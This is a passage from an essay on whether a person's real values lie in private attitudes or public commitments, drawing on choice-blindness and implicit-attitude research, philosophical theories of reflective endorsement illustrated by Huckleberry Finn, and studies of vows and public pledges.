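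*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, on whether such changes last. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. When they filled in a paper questionnaire a week later, 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were on the opposite side from the participant's original answer, compared with 12 and 17 per cent of unaltered answers. The shift was larger when participants had argued for the false answer than when they had only confirmed it.

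Those comparisons somewhat exaggerate the effect, because participants were less sure of the answers they let pass. A fairer test includes all the altered answers, even those that participants corrected. On that test, a week later the trick had moved opinions by about 5 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The change was modest, but it came from a few minutes' conversation in which nobody tried to persuade anyone. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, an account of the team's later research, cites this persistence in reply to critics who think the answers were more or less random. *Depolarizing American voters*, however, claims only that false feedback made Americans momentarily see themselves as more open to rival candidates.

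Some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, swapped people's choices between pictures on a computer while measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. In the second experiment, which used black-and-white faces and 23 other people, participants could later identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass.

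This is a serious objection to the claim that people are blind to their own choices, and a small case of public conduct misrepresenting private knowledge. It is less clear how far the objection applies to moral and political opinions, which Grassi and colleagues did not test. Someone who recognised the false answer and played along out of politeness would have had little reason to move towards it on a questionnaire a week later. The effect also appears outside politics. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people rating answers from AI systems failed to report 91 per cent of swaps.

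### What automatic responses predict

If what people say in private is unsteady, a settled attitude might still be found in responses they cannot easily control. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures such responses, but Meissner and colleagues found that it predicts behaviour only weakly. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019) reported slightly more favourable results in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*. They combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 people and found that IAT scores and stated attitudes each made a small separate contribution to predicting how people treated members of other groups (.14 for the test and .11 for stated attitudes, on a scale where 1 would be very strong). Depending on the method, correlations with behaviour ranged from almost none to a moderate .37.

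On these figures, people's words and their reaction times are about equally poor guides to their conduct. Neither figure supports the idea that the test reveals what someone really thinks while their words conceal it.

If automatic associations drove behaviour, changing them should change what people do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures shifted scores on implicit measures, usually slightly, but behaviour hardly changed, and the shifts in scores did not explain the changes that did occur. Most of the studies used a single short session, so they could not rule out that a large and lasting shift would affect behaviour. Still, the results make it hard to argue that automatic associations control what people do and are therefore their real attitudes.

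Automatic responses aren't especially steady, either. *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues, 2017) reports that when the same people were tested again after one or two months, the average correlation between the two occasions was .54 for implicit measures and .75 for what people said when asked directly. Pollsters trying to get past polite answers would face the same difficulty. *The Psychologist* describes research in which registered Democrats in particular seemed to agree with Donald Trump more on an implicit test, but the results were too noisy to be much use for improving polls.

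### Distortion or substance?

Psychologists have also tried to correct for people's wish to look good. They use questionnaires with statements that are admirable but unlikely to be true, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone." Someone who agrees with many of these gets a high social desirability score, and researchers can then adjust that person's other answers downwards. In doing so they assume, much as Kuran does, that removing the wish for approval leaves the person's true answers.

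In *Social Desirability Scales*, McCrae and Costa (1983) tested whether correcting people's descriptions of their own personalities for social desirability made them more accurate. They compared these descriptions with ones given by the people's husbands or wives. If the correction removed distortion, the corrected descriptions should have matched the spouses' better. They did not, and in most cases they matched less well. The likely reason is that many people who claim to be considerate and even-tempered really are, so the correction removed accurate information. The result is not conclusive, because spouses may share each other's flattering illusions, and removing a shared exaggeration from only one description would also make the two match less well.

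Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues reached a similar view about values in *Value Priorities and Social Desirability: Much Substance, Some Style* (1997). People with high social desirability scores tended to give more importance to values such as conformity and less to values such as stimulation. That makes sense if some people care about fitting in and say so honestly. Correcting their answers for social desirability would then remove one of the things they value.

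These findings concern a general tendency to give agreeable answers. They are much weaker evidence about pressure on a particular subject, which is what Kuran wrote about. A Soviet writer might have readily admitted to disliking several people and still have voted to denounce Pasternak.

Defenders of the private attitude have good evidence that privacy matters on sensitive subjects. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviews studies showing that people admit to more illegal drug use when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks them. The people who denied it to the interviewer still knew whether they had taken drugs. Privacy makes answers more accurate when people have something definite to hide, which can be a firm opinion as well as a fact. It helps much less when they have not formed an opinion, for example because they have never thought about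 who should own power stations.

### Which values hold steady

Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: people's answers stay consistent over time, stay consistent across different wordings of the same question, predict what they do, and fit with their related attitudes. Party loyalty does well by these standards. Strandberg and colleagues cite research that followed Americans for almost four decades and found that their party affiliation stayed the same. People also vote according to it, and it helped some Swedes resist the false totals. Opinions that people hold firmly and confidently do fairly well too. In both of the 2018 experiments, participants were surer of the answers they corrected than of those they let pass, and unaltered answers changed little on average.

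Opinions on complicated policies often change over time or with the wording of the question, and choices between unfamiliar bets or invented candidates change even more often. Broad values such as honesty or equality are harder to classify. A person may affirm them for decades in almost any wording, but Bicchieri reports that general attitudes are poor predictors of particular acts. These values pass the test of behaviour only when the person has some history of acting on them, including when it was inconvenient.

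The woman who has spoken up for equality at work for ten years may have such a history. If she also pays women fairly and says the same things in a confidential interview, her support for equality passes all the tests. Her brief prejudiced reaction is real, but there is little reason to think it is her settled attitude and that her principles hide it. Such automatic responses vary more from month to month than stated views do, and they predict conduct no better.

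Some biases, though, show up repeatedly in a person's decisions. *The Ethics of Alien Attitudes* discusses a professor who sincerely thinks that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but whose record of hiring and recommending people suggests otherwise. She learns of her bias only from the evidence, as a stranger might, and she rejects the bias. She may be unable to get rid of it by reconsidering, but she can ask colleagues to check her decisions. Frank, who distrusts feedback from female colleagues without noticing, could be in the same position. If he has done this for years, his distrust is steadier and affects his conduct more than many opinions people would readily call their own. His employer would learn more about it from five years of his staff appraisals than from his speeches or his IAT score.

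## Does reflective endorsement decide which attitude is a person's own?

Frank's distrust of his female colleagues may last for years and affect every appraisal he writes, but if someone showed him the pattern, he would probably be ashamed of it. Many philosophers think his shame matters more than how long the distrust has lasted. In their view, an attitude is a person's own if the person stands behind it. This is usually called reflective endorsement, which means approving of one's own attitude after considering it and its alternatives. If these philosophers are right, the drinker can feel a strong thirst when nobody is watching and still truthfully deny that he values drinking. These philosophers disagree about what standing behind an attitude involves.

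### Desires about desires

The best-known theory comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 essay reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their own desires. Wanting a drink is a first-order desire, and wanting to have that desire, or to be rid of it, is a second-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor has no wish to take the drug, so he does not want the craving to move him to act. Someone who does want a particular desire to move him to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

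Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and all take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win, though it never does. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires but does not care which wins. The unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain, so he, unlike the willing addict, can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. As Sripada (2017) notes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, neither of these two controls what he does, so the difference between them is in what their actions express about them.

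The drinker resembles the unwilling addict if he wants his desire for sobriety to win. His pledge is evidence that he wants this, but he could have made the same pledge just to end a quarrel with his wife, while hoping that his thirst would win. Frankfurt also requires less than reflective endorsement, since he allows that people may form second-order volitions without serious thought about what is at stake.

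Gary Watson raises the main objection in *Free Agency* (1975), arguing that a second-order volition is just one more desire, and that a person might not care whether it wins either. If a third-order desire has to support it, the same question arises about that desire, without end. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson replies that this either stops the regress arbitrarily or shows that commitment matters rather than the hierarchy of desires. People can, after all, commit themselves directly to a course of action, and they usually ask what is worth doing before they ask which of their desires should win.

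According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* describes his revised view that people make a desire fully their own by deciding, without reservation, to endorse it. Someone who does this with no unresolved conflict is wholehearted. A drinker who has made up his mind to stay sober can be wholehearted and still crave a drink, but he is not wholehearted if he wonders every evening whether sobriety is worth it. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun objects that wholeheartedness sometimes requires giving up too much, because people can have good reasons to leave a conflict unresolved. A woman who cannot decide between her work and caring for her sick father may value both, and she would not understand her values better if she stopped caring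 about one of them.

### Valuing and wanting

Watson instead separates valuing from wanting. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player who wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees anything good in acting on the desire. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that the person would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

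The cool moment matters because a desire can temporarily distort a person's judgement. In the evening, the drinker may sincerely think that one glass would do no harm. If he thought otherwise that morning and regrets the evening opinion the next day, Watson would doubt that it reflects the drinker's values. Even if someone professes a value in a cool moment, Watson would conclude that they do not hold it if it never inclines them to act when the occasion calls for it.

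Watson also denies that every scruple is a value. Someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married. Watson thinks this aversion comes only from upbringing and is no more a value than hunger is. He is less sceptical about the judgment of a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason at all to act on them. Proponents of preference inversion would reply that this man has deceived himself because he fears punishment. Watson could accept that explanation if they had evidence for it, since he excludes self-deception from the cool moment. But they could not infer that the man really values what he desires just because he feels the desire and other people condemn it.

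A harder problem for Watson is that people can feel alienated from their own judgements. A lawyer may calmly conclude that the law is the best use of her talents, be unable to fault the reasoning, and still feel that the conclusion is her father's. By Watson's definition, her career is one of her values as long as she would defend it and it has some influence on her actions, though she might describe her view of it as only an opinion.

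### Identities and policies

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, connects endorsement with a person's sense of who they are, which she calls practical identity. *«Practical Identity» and Morality According to Korsgaard* quotes her explanation of it as a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living and their actions worth doing. Being a parent, a friend or a member of a religion can each be a practical identity. If the drinker values himself as a father whose children can rely on him, he has a reason to refuse a drink however thirsty he is.

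In later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard adds that people should act on principles that their future selves could also endorse on reflection. She discusses a Russian nobleman who plans to make a fortune and give it to the needy. He expects to lose his ideals by the time he is rich, so he makes his wife promise to give the money away even if he protests. Korsgaard thinks he is treating his future self as a stranger. The drinker who asks his family to hold him to his pledge differs from the nobleman because he expects only a craving, whereas the nobleman expects to change his mind. If the drinker still thinks on his worst evenings that sobriety is best, his family is helping him keep a principle he has never given up.

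Korsgaard goes further, arguing that nobody can be an agent without unifying themselves under principles of this kind, and that these principles will turn out to be moral ones. The philosopher David Enoch replies that someone could do without this kind of agency and still get things done with a close substitute, which he calls "shmagency". If Enoch is right, practical identity may still describe how many people decide which of their attitudes to endorse, but it would not show that everyone has to decide this way or that the results will be morally good.

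Michael Bratman relies on plans instead. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he points out that adults reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as carrying out projects over time. For Bratman, a self-governing policy is a standing intention about how much weight to give particular desires when deciding what to do. The drinker might have a policy of never counting the pleasure of a drink as a reason to have one, so that he would not have to reconsider the question every evening.

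Bratman gives such policies a special role because they link what a person does now with what they did before and will do later. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that this is why he thinks a person is in control when these policies control their desires. The review also notes that people can form an intention against their better judgement and feel alienated from what they then do. That is a reason to look at standing policies instead of single intentions, but people can feel alienated from a policy too. A woman who resolved at thirty never to forgive her brother may still be following the resolution at fifty and wish she could stop.

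### Caring without endorsing

Other philosophers doubt that people need to endorse an attitude for it to be their own. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* calls their theories "anti-reflectivist", because they treat what a person cares about as the person's own, whether or not the person approves of it or even knows it. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, refuse to identify the self with reason or any other single part of the mind. On their account, an action expresses a person to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are well integrated, meaning that they are deep-seated and conflict little with the person's other deep-seated beliefs and desires.

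This theory may well favour the drinker's sobriety. His thirst is deep-seated, but it conflicts with his love for his children and his pride in his work, while the wish to stay sober fits with both. This would be true even if he had never thought about which desire he wanted to act on. But suppose he has no children, all his friendships began in one pub, and he feels at ease only there. If his pledge is an isolated resolution, however sincere, the whole-self theory favours the drinking much more than Frankfurt's theory does.

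Chandra Sripada also looks to what people care about. To care about something, in this sense, is roughly to be disposed to act for its sake, to worry when it is under threat and to be glad when it does well. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, credit Sripada with the condition that an action expresses a care only if the care causes the action and the action is in harmony with the care. For example, a father might worry so much about his children that he drinks to calm himself. His care for them causes the drinking, but the drinking does not express it, because it harms them.

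These theories can explain why people's feelings sometimes show what matters to them better than their opinions do. They have more trouble with people who disapprove of their own cares. A man may worry constantly about his reputation, feel crushed by every slight, and think this is the pettiest thing about himself. Reputation clearly matters to him, but valuing it would require treating it as worth caring about, and he does not. Shoemaker responds by including both cares and considered commitments in a person's deep self, and by accepting that someone whose cares and commitments conflict really is ambivalent. This describes the man well, but it does not decide between his two attitudes.

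### Huckleberry Finn

The standard test case for these theories comes from Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach what they think is free territory, Huck's conscience begins to torment him, because he believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck. When Jim talks about having his children stolen out of slavery if their owner won't sell them, Huck is horrified and sets off in a canoe to report him. Two men hunting for runaway slaves stop Huck and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to say that Jim is black but cannot get the words out, and says that he is white. Huck then decides that he himself is weak and wicked.

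Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, sees Huck's case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Sympathy wins, even though Bennett thinks all the reasons are on the side of Huck's conscience. When Jim calls him his only friend, Huck just feels sick, without considering what friends owe each other. Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps and suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions. Bennett thinks Himmler sincerely believed in his principles and acted on them against his sympathies. But Bennett does not conclude that sympathy should always win, since a mother may be right to hand her terrified child to a doctor. He advises people to test their principles against their sympathies and revise the principles when the conflict becomes intolerable.

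On this reading, Huck accepts the values of slave-owning Missouri and fails to live up to them. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, gives him more credit. During the journey, Huck talks with Jim, shares his superstitions and is surprised to find himself apologising to him. Arpaly suggests that Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he has never put this into words, and that this is largely why he cannot turn Jim in. He therefore acts for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly calls doing the right thing against one's own better judgement "inverse akrasia". Her more everyday example is a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping other students. He may sincerely endorse what he preaches, but his friends would be foolish to believe that he values only himself.

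An endorsement theorist could reply that Huck's conscience is like the aversion to divorce, a product of upbringing that he has never examined. The comparison only partly holds, because the person in Watson's example sees no justification for staying married, whereas Huck looks for an excuse to keep Jim's secret and cannot find one. The theorist could insist that Huck's judgement counts as reflective only if he has questioned slavery itself. But by that standard most people value very little, since few have examined the principles they grew up with.

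Frankfurt's theory allows a better reply, because in his view people can endorse a desire without thinking it is morally good. Later in the novel, Huck writes a note telling Miss Watson where Jim is, then tears it up and declares he is willing to go to hell for trying to free him. He still believes that helping Jim is wrong, but he now wants to act on his loyalty, whereas in the canoe he had wanted to act on his conscience. An endorsement theorist can therefore say that Huck had not yet made his loyalty fully his own when he met the slave hunters. Arpaly could answer that Huck already cared about Jim in the canoe, and that by tearing up the note he only accepted this about himself.

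Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, thinks that Bennett and Arpaly both misread the novel. In its last chapters, Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer drag out Jim's escape from a locked cabin for three weeks so that Tom can act out scenes from adventure stories. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked. Clarke also points out that when Jim spoke of stealing his children, Huck felt sorry for their owner and not for them. The society that taught Huck his principles had also influenced his sympathies, so they were a poor check on those principles.

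Clarke's evidence makes it hard to believe that Huck fully recognised Jim as a person or that his concern for Jim was well integrated with the rest of his character. But it does not rule out that someone can care about something without endorsing it, as Arpaly's student also seems to do. Readers still have reason to be cautious about their own reaction to Huck, because Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, in *The True Self*, review experiments in which people tended to attribute to someone's true self whatever they themselves considered good.

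### Endorsement in public and in private

When Huck writes the note to Miss Watson and tears it up, Jim is a captive elsewhere and nobody who matters to Huck is watching, yet his conscience and his loyalty are both at work. His trouble is therefore a conflict between two private attitudes, and privacy cannot settle it. More generally, whether an attitude is private depends on who is watching, and whether a person endorses it depends on what they think of it, so all four combinations occur:

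| | Endorsed on reflection | Not endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Public commitment** | A drinker's pledge, if he wants to stay sober | The greengrocer's slogan |
| **Private attitude** | A Soviet writer's hidden admiration for *Doctor Zhivago* | Jesse Jackson's relief at seeing a white person behind him |

The Soviet writer who admired the novel and voted to denounce its author could have defended his admiration to himself. Jackson's relief was just as private, but it pained him. If private attitudes always showed what a person values, Jackson's relief would count as much as the writer's admiration, and so would the drinker's thirst.

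People can stop endorsing an attitude or come to endorse one they used to reject. A greengrocer who believed in the unity of the workers at twenty but no longer thinks about it has stopped endorsing the slogan in his window, even though the sign is the same. A drinker who pledged to abstain might conclude, after careful thought and with a clear head, that a glass of wine on Sundays would do him no harm. His pledge would then no longer match what he endorses, even if his family still had every right to hold him to it.

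Defenders of public commitments can therefore use these theories against the claim that people's real values are whatever they favour when nobody is watching. But the theories give no weight to publicity itself. If the drinker had silently resolved to stop drinking and told nobody, Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman could say the same about his thirst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that the commitments people build their lives around can be public or private. Making a commitment public gives other people evidence of what someone endorses, though the evidence is weak if the person had no real choice about making it. Defenders of public commitments need a different argument to show that the public act itself matters.

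### When social pressure shapes reflection

In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson raised a difficulty for endorsement theories that he admits applies to his own. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose government conditions them from birth to like their place in society, might want exactly the desires they have and act on them without conflict. Faraci and Shoemaker discuss a similar case, the philosopher Susan Wolf's JoJo. JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, grows up to be like his father and fully endorses his father's values when he has a peasant tortured on a whim. The woman who says, alone and unafraid, that girls do not need schooling may also endorse her opinion after thinking about it as carefully as she can.

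Frankfurt would accept that these attitudes are the person's own. He says that if someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both that person and the addict may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. Frankfurt's view is easier to accept about JoJo than it first seems, because calling cruelty one of JoJo's values does not excuse it. It is harder to accept about the woman, because the opinion she endorses serves other people at the expense of girls like her.

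Endorsement theorists could also ask whether she would still hold her opinion if she learned how she formed it and met women who had been to school. This test would expose some opinions that people hold only because they have never heard an alternative. It would not remove every influence, since she would have to judge what she learned by standards that the same community taught her. Reflection can also be influenced as it happens. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, participants' views shifted towards answers they had never given as they argued for them.

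But Watson points out that people cannot step back from all their values at once, and can only reject some of them from the standpoint of others. Someone whose upbringing was bad in many ways may therefore still have values they can use to criticise it. As Clarke notes, Huck strongly disapproved of selling members of an enslaved family to different owners. If someone had asked him why it was wrong to part those families but also wrong for Jim to take back his own children, he would have had to think about slavery, and could have done so using only principles he already held.

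## What does a public commitment do besides report an attitude?

A drinker who silently resolves to give up alcohol may endorse sobriety as firmly as one who tells his family. But the man who tells his family has also changed what other people expect of him. His wife can remind him of what he said, his friends can stop offering him beer, and he can let them down by drinking again.

Reporting an attitude differs from committing oneself to something. If a man tells his family in January, "I want to stop drinking," he reports a wish, and the report is false if he has no such wish. If he tells them, "I will not drink again," he commits himself. If he then drinks in March, he has broken his word, but that would not mean he lied in January. Even if he never meant to stop, and so misled his family about his intentions, they can still hold him to what he said.

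Many statements of value both report an attitude and commit the speaker to it. When a manager tells her staff "I believe in equal pay", for example, she makes an avowal, a first-person declaration that does both.

A commitment can bind people who care little about it. Golden, in *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, uses the philosopher Robert Pippin's distinction between surface and depth commitment. People who undertake to vote have a surface commitment to vote only once and in the right precinct, even if they never think about those rules. They have a depth commitment if they care enough about voting to give up other things they value for it. A declaration is enough to create a surface commitment. The manager's staff would have to see what she does when equal pay is expensive to find out whether she has a depth commitment to it.

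### Expressing what one stands for

People often act to show what they stand for, even when they don't expect to achieve anything else by it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson builds a theory of value on this idea in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways, such as by loving, respecting or using them, and that each way has its own standards for what to notice, feel and do. On her account, acting rationally means expressing these attitudes adequately. Because shared norms largely settle what an action expresses, nobody can decide alone what counts as respect. A man who skips a colleague's funeral to watch football has not expressed respect for her, even if he thinks well of her.

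Anderson's theory, unlike Frankfurt's, gives public conduct a part in valuing. In her theory, valuing also involves feeling and deliberation, so a gesture without either is not enough. Some people at the funeral may have gone because their boss was going, and the theory does not imply that they respected the woman.

Expression does not require an audience. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argue in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that people vote much as fans cheer for a team, because one ballot hardly ever changes the result. Suppose a measure to help the poor would cost a voter £500 in tax, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Voting for it then costs her a twentieth of a penny on average. Her vote may show what she believes when her own money is not distracting her, or it may show only that she is generous when it costs her almost nothing.

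### Binding one's later self

The drinker expects his wishes to change by the evening. Savani, in a thesis on commitment devices, attributes this kind of change to present bias, in which people settle on the best course in advance, then delay or quit because they give too much weight to immediate gains. The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin describe it as a contest between a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer. The planner can win by self-binding, which means acting now to make a resolution harder to break later or to penalize breaking it.

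The standard example of self-binding is Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) counts an act as self-binding only if it sets up some process in the outside world. A drinker who tells his friends that he will stop meets this condition because he cannot make them forget, whereas a silent resolution does not because he can drop it without anyone knowing. The economist Thomas Schelling described a harsher method at a clinic in Denver. Cocaine addicts there could write a letter confessing their addiction, as one doctor did to his licensing board, and the clinic would mail it if a random test found cocaine.

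Here is how a vow before friends might work, using invented numbers. Suppose a drink brings the drinker a benefit of 5 when he has it and a harm of 8 later, and that he gives later effects half the weight of immediate ones. Breaking the vow in front of his friends would add an immediate loss of 2 from embarrassment.

| When he compares | Value of drinking | Later cost, as he sees it | What he favours |
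|---|---|---|---|
| A day ahead, without a vow | 2.5 | 4 | Abstaining |
| At the moment of choice, without a vow | 5 | 4 | Drinking |
| At the moment of choice, with a vow | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 | Abstaining |

A day ahead, both the pleasure and the harm of drinking are in the future, so he halves both and plans to abstain. When the drink is in front of him, he halves only the harm. The vow is enough to restore his original plan, and if he keeps the vow, he avoids the loss of 2.

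Whether embarrassment deters him depends on when he expects it and how likely he thinks it is. If his friends found out only the next day, he would count the loss as 1, and drinking and abstaining would be equal at 5 each. If he thinks there is less than an even chance that they will notice, the expected loss falls below 1 and he drinks. These calculations assume that he minds only being caught, but many people would be ashamed of breaking a vow even if nobody knew.

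### Choosing the pressure oneself

The drinker orders water when his friends are watching, but he would order whisky if he didn't have their opinion to consider. This is preference falsification by Kuran's definition, as was the Soviet writers' vote to denounce Pasternak. Unlike the writers, though, the drinker arranged to be under this pressure so that he would order water.

He also has two private preferences. In confidence, he would say on Monday that he wanted to abstain on Tuesday, but on Tuesday evening he would say that he wanted the whisky. His friends' presence makes him act on Monday's preference instead of Tuesday's. Anyone who says that this pressure distorts what he really wants needs a reason to favor Tuesday's preference, and privacy isn't one, since both preferences are private. Keeping the vow doesn't require him to deceive his friends either, because they know why he made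 it. He would mislead them only if he claimed to have lost his taste for whisky.

Consent does not excuse every kind of pressure. A drinker who pledged to quit only to keep his job has hardly consented. One who pledged freely accepted that his friends would be disappointed if he drank, but he did not agree to let them beat him.

People can also consent to something and later have good reason to withdraw. Schelling discusses a woman who, before giving birth, asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic even if she begs for it during labour. He does not think her earlier request should automatically override the later one. One reason to favour the later request is that she may not have known how much labour would hurt. The drinker, by contrast, learns nothing new from his craving, since he made the vow because of it. If he learned on Tuesday that his doctor had been wrong about his liver, his friends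 would have more reason to reconsider.

### Giving others something to rely on

The drinker's wife may take a job with night shifts because he has promised to stay sober while he looks after the children. If he then drinks, she can complain that she relied on his promise, whatever his private attitude was when he made it.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains complaints like this through joint commitment. When two people agree to go for a walk together, they commit themselves as a pair, and neither can end the commitment alone. If one of them walks off without a word, the other is entitled to object. Someone who had only decided to take a walk could turn back without explaining it to anyone.

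Assurance can make it easier for people to act, as well as harder to back out. *Commit* (2024) describes online groups whose members committed to taking part. One member found it easier to post because the others had the same requirement and would probably reply. The researchers think the commitment would have been far less effective if only one member had known about it.

Public pledges are particularly useful when people need one another's cooperation. *Social and financial incentives for overcoming a collective action problem* describes a sanitation project in which members of neighbouring households promised "before everyone present" to do their best to provide hygienic latrines for themselves and their neighbours. In other groups, each household made the same pledge privately to a visiting health worker, so even the private pledges had a witness.

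People tend to underestimate how often others keep their promises. *Promises on the go* cites experiments in which the vast majority of participants kept their word, while others' estimates of how many would do so were up to 40 per cent too low. Thomas Hobbes likewise thought that promises do not bind people without some penalty for breaking them.

A promise that others can rely on does not show that the person who made it values what it requires. Gilbert argues that even coerced agreements create obligations, although people may have excellent reasons not to fulfil them. If a Soviet writer had agreed under threat to denounce Pasternak, he would have owed the union a denunciation in Gilbert's sense, but his agreement would not show that he valued denouncing Pasternak.

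### Acting against one's own preference

In the invented example, the drinker keeps his vow because breaking it has become the worse option for him. But people sometimes keep their word when breaking it would suit them better. The economist Amartya Sen explains such cases in "Rational Fools" (1977) by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because knowing about it makes them ill is acting from sympathy, and will feel better if they succeed. Someone whose own welfare is unaffected, but who thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, shows commitment. For Sen, someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves them worse off than an available alternative.

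Suppose the drinker is alone in a hotel where nobody will find out what he does. He no longer risks embarrassment, so the whisky is again worth 5 against a cost of 4. If he still refuses it because his wife is relying on him, he is committed in Sen's sense.

Daniel Hausman, who defends preference purification, objects to saying that such a person acts against his own preference. If a preference is a ranking that takes everything into account, including his wife's trust, then the drinker prefers to refuse, just as the customer with the allergy prefers vanilla. That seems right about the word "preference", but Sen's distinction still holds, because what the drinker would enjoy in the hotel differs from what he has reason to do there. He can also act on a commitment to his wife when she is not watching.

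### Do pledges change what people do?

Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, tested whether drinkers want to commit themselves to staying sober. He asked 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, to visit an office every day for three weeks and take a breath test. He offered some drivers money for arriving sober, paid others a similar amount whatever they had drunk, and let the rest choose between the two. More than a third preferred the sobriety payments even when the unconditional payments were more than they could earn by staying sober. They were giving up about 10 per cent of their daily income, which makes sense if they expected that they would otherwise drink more than they wanted to.

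The sobriety payments raised the proportion of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points. But the men mostly moved their drinking to later in the day and drank about as much overall, though they saved about 50 per cent more money. The payments had the same weakness as a vow that depends on friends noticing, because the men could still drink when nobody was measuring.

Announcing an intention can even reduce the effort people put into it. In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues asked 49 psychology students in Germany to write down two plans for their studies in the coming week. An experimenter read some students' plans and told the others that the page was there by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, the students whose plans had been read reported acting on them on an average of 1.9 days, compared with 2.7 days for the others.

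In another of their experiments, students said they intended to watch recordings of therapy sessions. Among those strongly committed to becoming clinical psychologists, students whose intention the experimenter had noticed watched for 28 minutes, and the others watched for 39. The less committed students watched for about 31 minutes either way. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that when other people notice someone's intention, that person gets a premature sense of already being what they want to become. In support of this, law students who had told a small group their career plans felt more like lawyers than those who had not.

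The samples were small, and the result for strongly committed students rests on about a dozen people. The audience also differed from the drinker's family, because the experimenter only looked at what the students had written and did not rely on them to do it. The students had therefore expressed an intention without giving anyone much assurance. Gollwitzer and colleagues ask whether people could avoid the effect by making their intentions specific enough for an audience to check. Glessmer (2025), in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, looked through later research and found no clear answer.

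Ohio State University's *Share your goals* (2019) reports results that point the other way. Howard Klein and colleagues asked 171 students to move a slider on a screen to the number 50 as often as they could, then to set a goal for a second attempt. An assistant checked some of the goals. For some students, he wore a suit and introduced himself as a doctoral student with expertise in the subject. For others, he dressed casually and said he attended a community college. Students who showed their goals to the man in the suit did better than the rest, while those who showed them to him in casual clothes did no better than students who showed them to nobody.

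The full paper, *When goals are known* (2019), attributes the benefit to people's concern about how their audience would judge them. That concern resembles the immediate loss of 2 in the drinker's case, which would be small if he did not care what his friends thought. The researchers also followed 292 students for a semester. Students who told people of higher status about their target grades were more likely to reach those grades than students who told people of lower status.

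Reviews of many experiments moderately support public commitment. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* combined 384 tests from 141 papers, with 16,523 participants. Setting a goal had a small positive effect (0.34 standard deviations). The effect was larger in studies where people set their goals publicly, but those studies may have differed from the others in other ways. In 21 tests that combined a goal with a contract signed before a witness, the effect was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance. Nearly half of all the tests used mental tasks such as mazes, which few people consider a matter of principle.

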